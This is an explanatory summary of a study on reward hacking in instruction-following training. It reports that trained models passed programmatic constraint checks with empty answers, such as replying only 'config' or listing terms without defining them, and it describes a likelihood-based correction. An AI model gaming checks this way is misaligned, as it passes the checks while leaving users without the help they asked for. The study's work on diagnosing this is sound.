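Judges make mistakes, but a program can check some requirements instead. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on requests with one to five such requirements and rewarded them for the share they met. They used five model settings, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On the benchmark IFBench, the average score for meeting requirements rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

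One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model wrote the four words, each after a "!?!?", and defined none of them. Another user asked for an explanation of some code, with no word repeated more than five times, and the model's entire answer was "config". Both answers passed. Larger models do this too. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well, but when the same request also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,".

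A difficult constraint can make even the best possible answer worse, so some loss of quality may be justified when the model follows it. Answers that went from failing to passing lost 2.05 points on average. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on requests where the model had already met the constraints before training, with no improvement in meeting them to justify the loss.

Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring how likely the original model would be to write the same answer if the request had no constraints. An answer like "config" is very unlikely. Their method gives a small bonus to answers at least as likely as the original model's attempt at the constrained request. It gives no reward at all to answers more likely than the model's attempt at the unconstrained request, because rewarding likelihood without a limit produced long, repetitive text. Average quality stayed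 at 4.59, but the constraint score reached only 34.6%, less than half of the original gain.

They also tested the models on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, whose checklists cover more of what the user asked for. Ordinary training improved on the starting models in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while the corrected method did so in 40. For the smallest model, ordinary training raised the IFBench score from 22.2% to 41.4% but lowered the pass rate on AdvancedIF's single requests from 18.1% to 12.4%. Testing only the narrow constraints would have missed this decline, which appeared on broader checklists that the model had not trained on.
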